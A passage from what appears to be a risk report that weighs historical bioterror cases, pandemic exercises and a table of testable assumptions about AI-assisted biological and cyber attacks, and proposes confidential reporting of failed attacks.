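In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food, making 751 people ill but killing no one. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The deliberate cause became known only about a year later, after the group's leader accused former aides. This counts against assuming that authorities will quickly recognize an outbreak as an attack.

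The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and several years, and it repeatedly attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s. None of these is known to have killed anyone, although its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 did. The failures are evidence that resources and general scientific training weren't enough for a deadly biological attack at the time, but we can't infer from them whether a model that helps people find their mistakes would have changed the outcome.

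The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government biodefense laboratory had sent them, though a later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the case supports treating insiders separately.

None of the three attacks started an epidemic, so they can't be used to check Righetti's 20 percent chance that an attack grows into one, or the estimate of 2.5 million deaths. The absence of AI-enabled epidemics so far is also weak evidence. Righetti's main AI scenario puts the risk of an epidemic at 1 percent a year, so three years without one would be 97 percent likely. Without AI's help, the estimated risk is 0.15 percent a year and three years without an epidemic would be 99.6 percent likely, so it would take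 decades of observation to tell the two estimates apart.

Preparedness exercises test how well officials would respond. In Crimson Contagion, a 2019 US government exercise about an influenza pandemic, officials found confusion over who was in charge and shortages of supplies. Both problems reappeared in the COVID-19 pandemic a few months later, which suggests that a good exercise can find real weaknesses. But the exercise's toll of 586,000 American deaths was part of the scenario, so citing it as evidence of how many people an attack would kill would be circular. The same caution applies to Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. Its designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which other researchers thought was too high.

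Natural outbreaks are better evidence about the exposed population, because real people fall ill and real hospitals treat them. They can show how long detection takes in different places, or how death rates vary with age and access to care, but not how a deliberate attacker would choose a time and place.

### What would count against each assumption

An assumption is of little use in a register if no observation could contradict it. For each assumption, the table gives an observation that could contradict it and the status as of December 2026.

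| Assumption | What would count against it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak networks represent many victims | Most AI-assisted break-ins get past current software and extra login checks | Well supported |
| Attackers with AI avoid hardened targets | Repeated break-ins at organizations whose controls an outsider had verified | Some support from one campaign |
| Victims run software that is weeks out of date | The median time to fix known exploited flaws falls to a few days, and most of them get fixed | Well supported |
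| Nobody responds before the attack is over | Similar companies regularly cut off intruders within hours | Plausible for known victims, unclear for others |
| Email trials represent fraud against companies | Most break-ins by deception start with a call or text | Already doubtful |
| Attackers ignore most new flaws | The exploited share rises steadily after allowing for late evidence | Holds so far |
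| Old attack rates predict new ones | Attacks rise soon after their cost falls | Already doubtful |
| Novices with AI still fail at laboratory work | Many novices succeed in a repeat of the 2025 trial with current models | Unknown |
| DNA suppliers stop dangerous orders | Suppliers fill such orders in authorized tests | Practices vary |
| Health agencies detect an outbreak early | Natural outbreaks spread widely before anyone reports them | Varies by place |

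The second row is the hardest to check because it requires a record of failed attacks. Companies rarely publish such records, but they could report failed attacks confidentially to an agency such as the NCSC, much as pilots report near misses. Each report would need only the date, the defenses in place, the signs of AI use and the point where the attack stopped. Even a few hundred reports would help show whether attackers fail against hardened networks or don't try to attack them.
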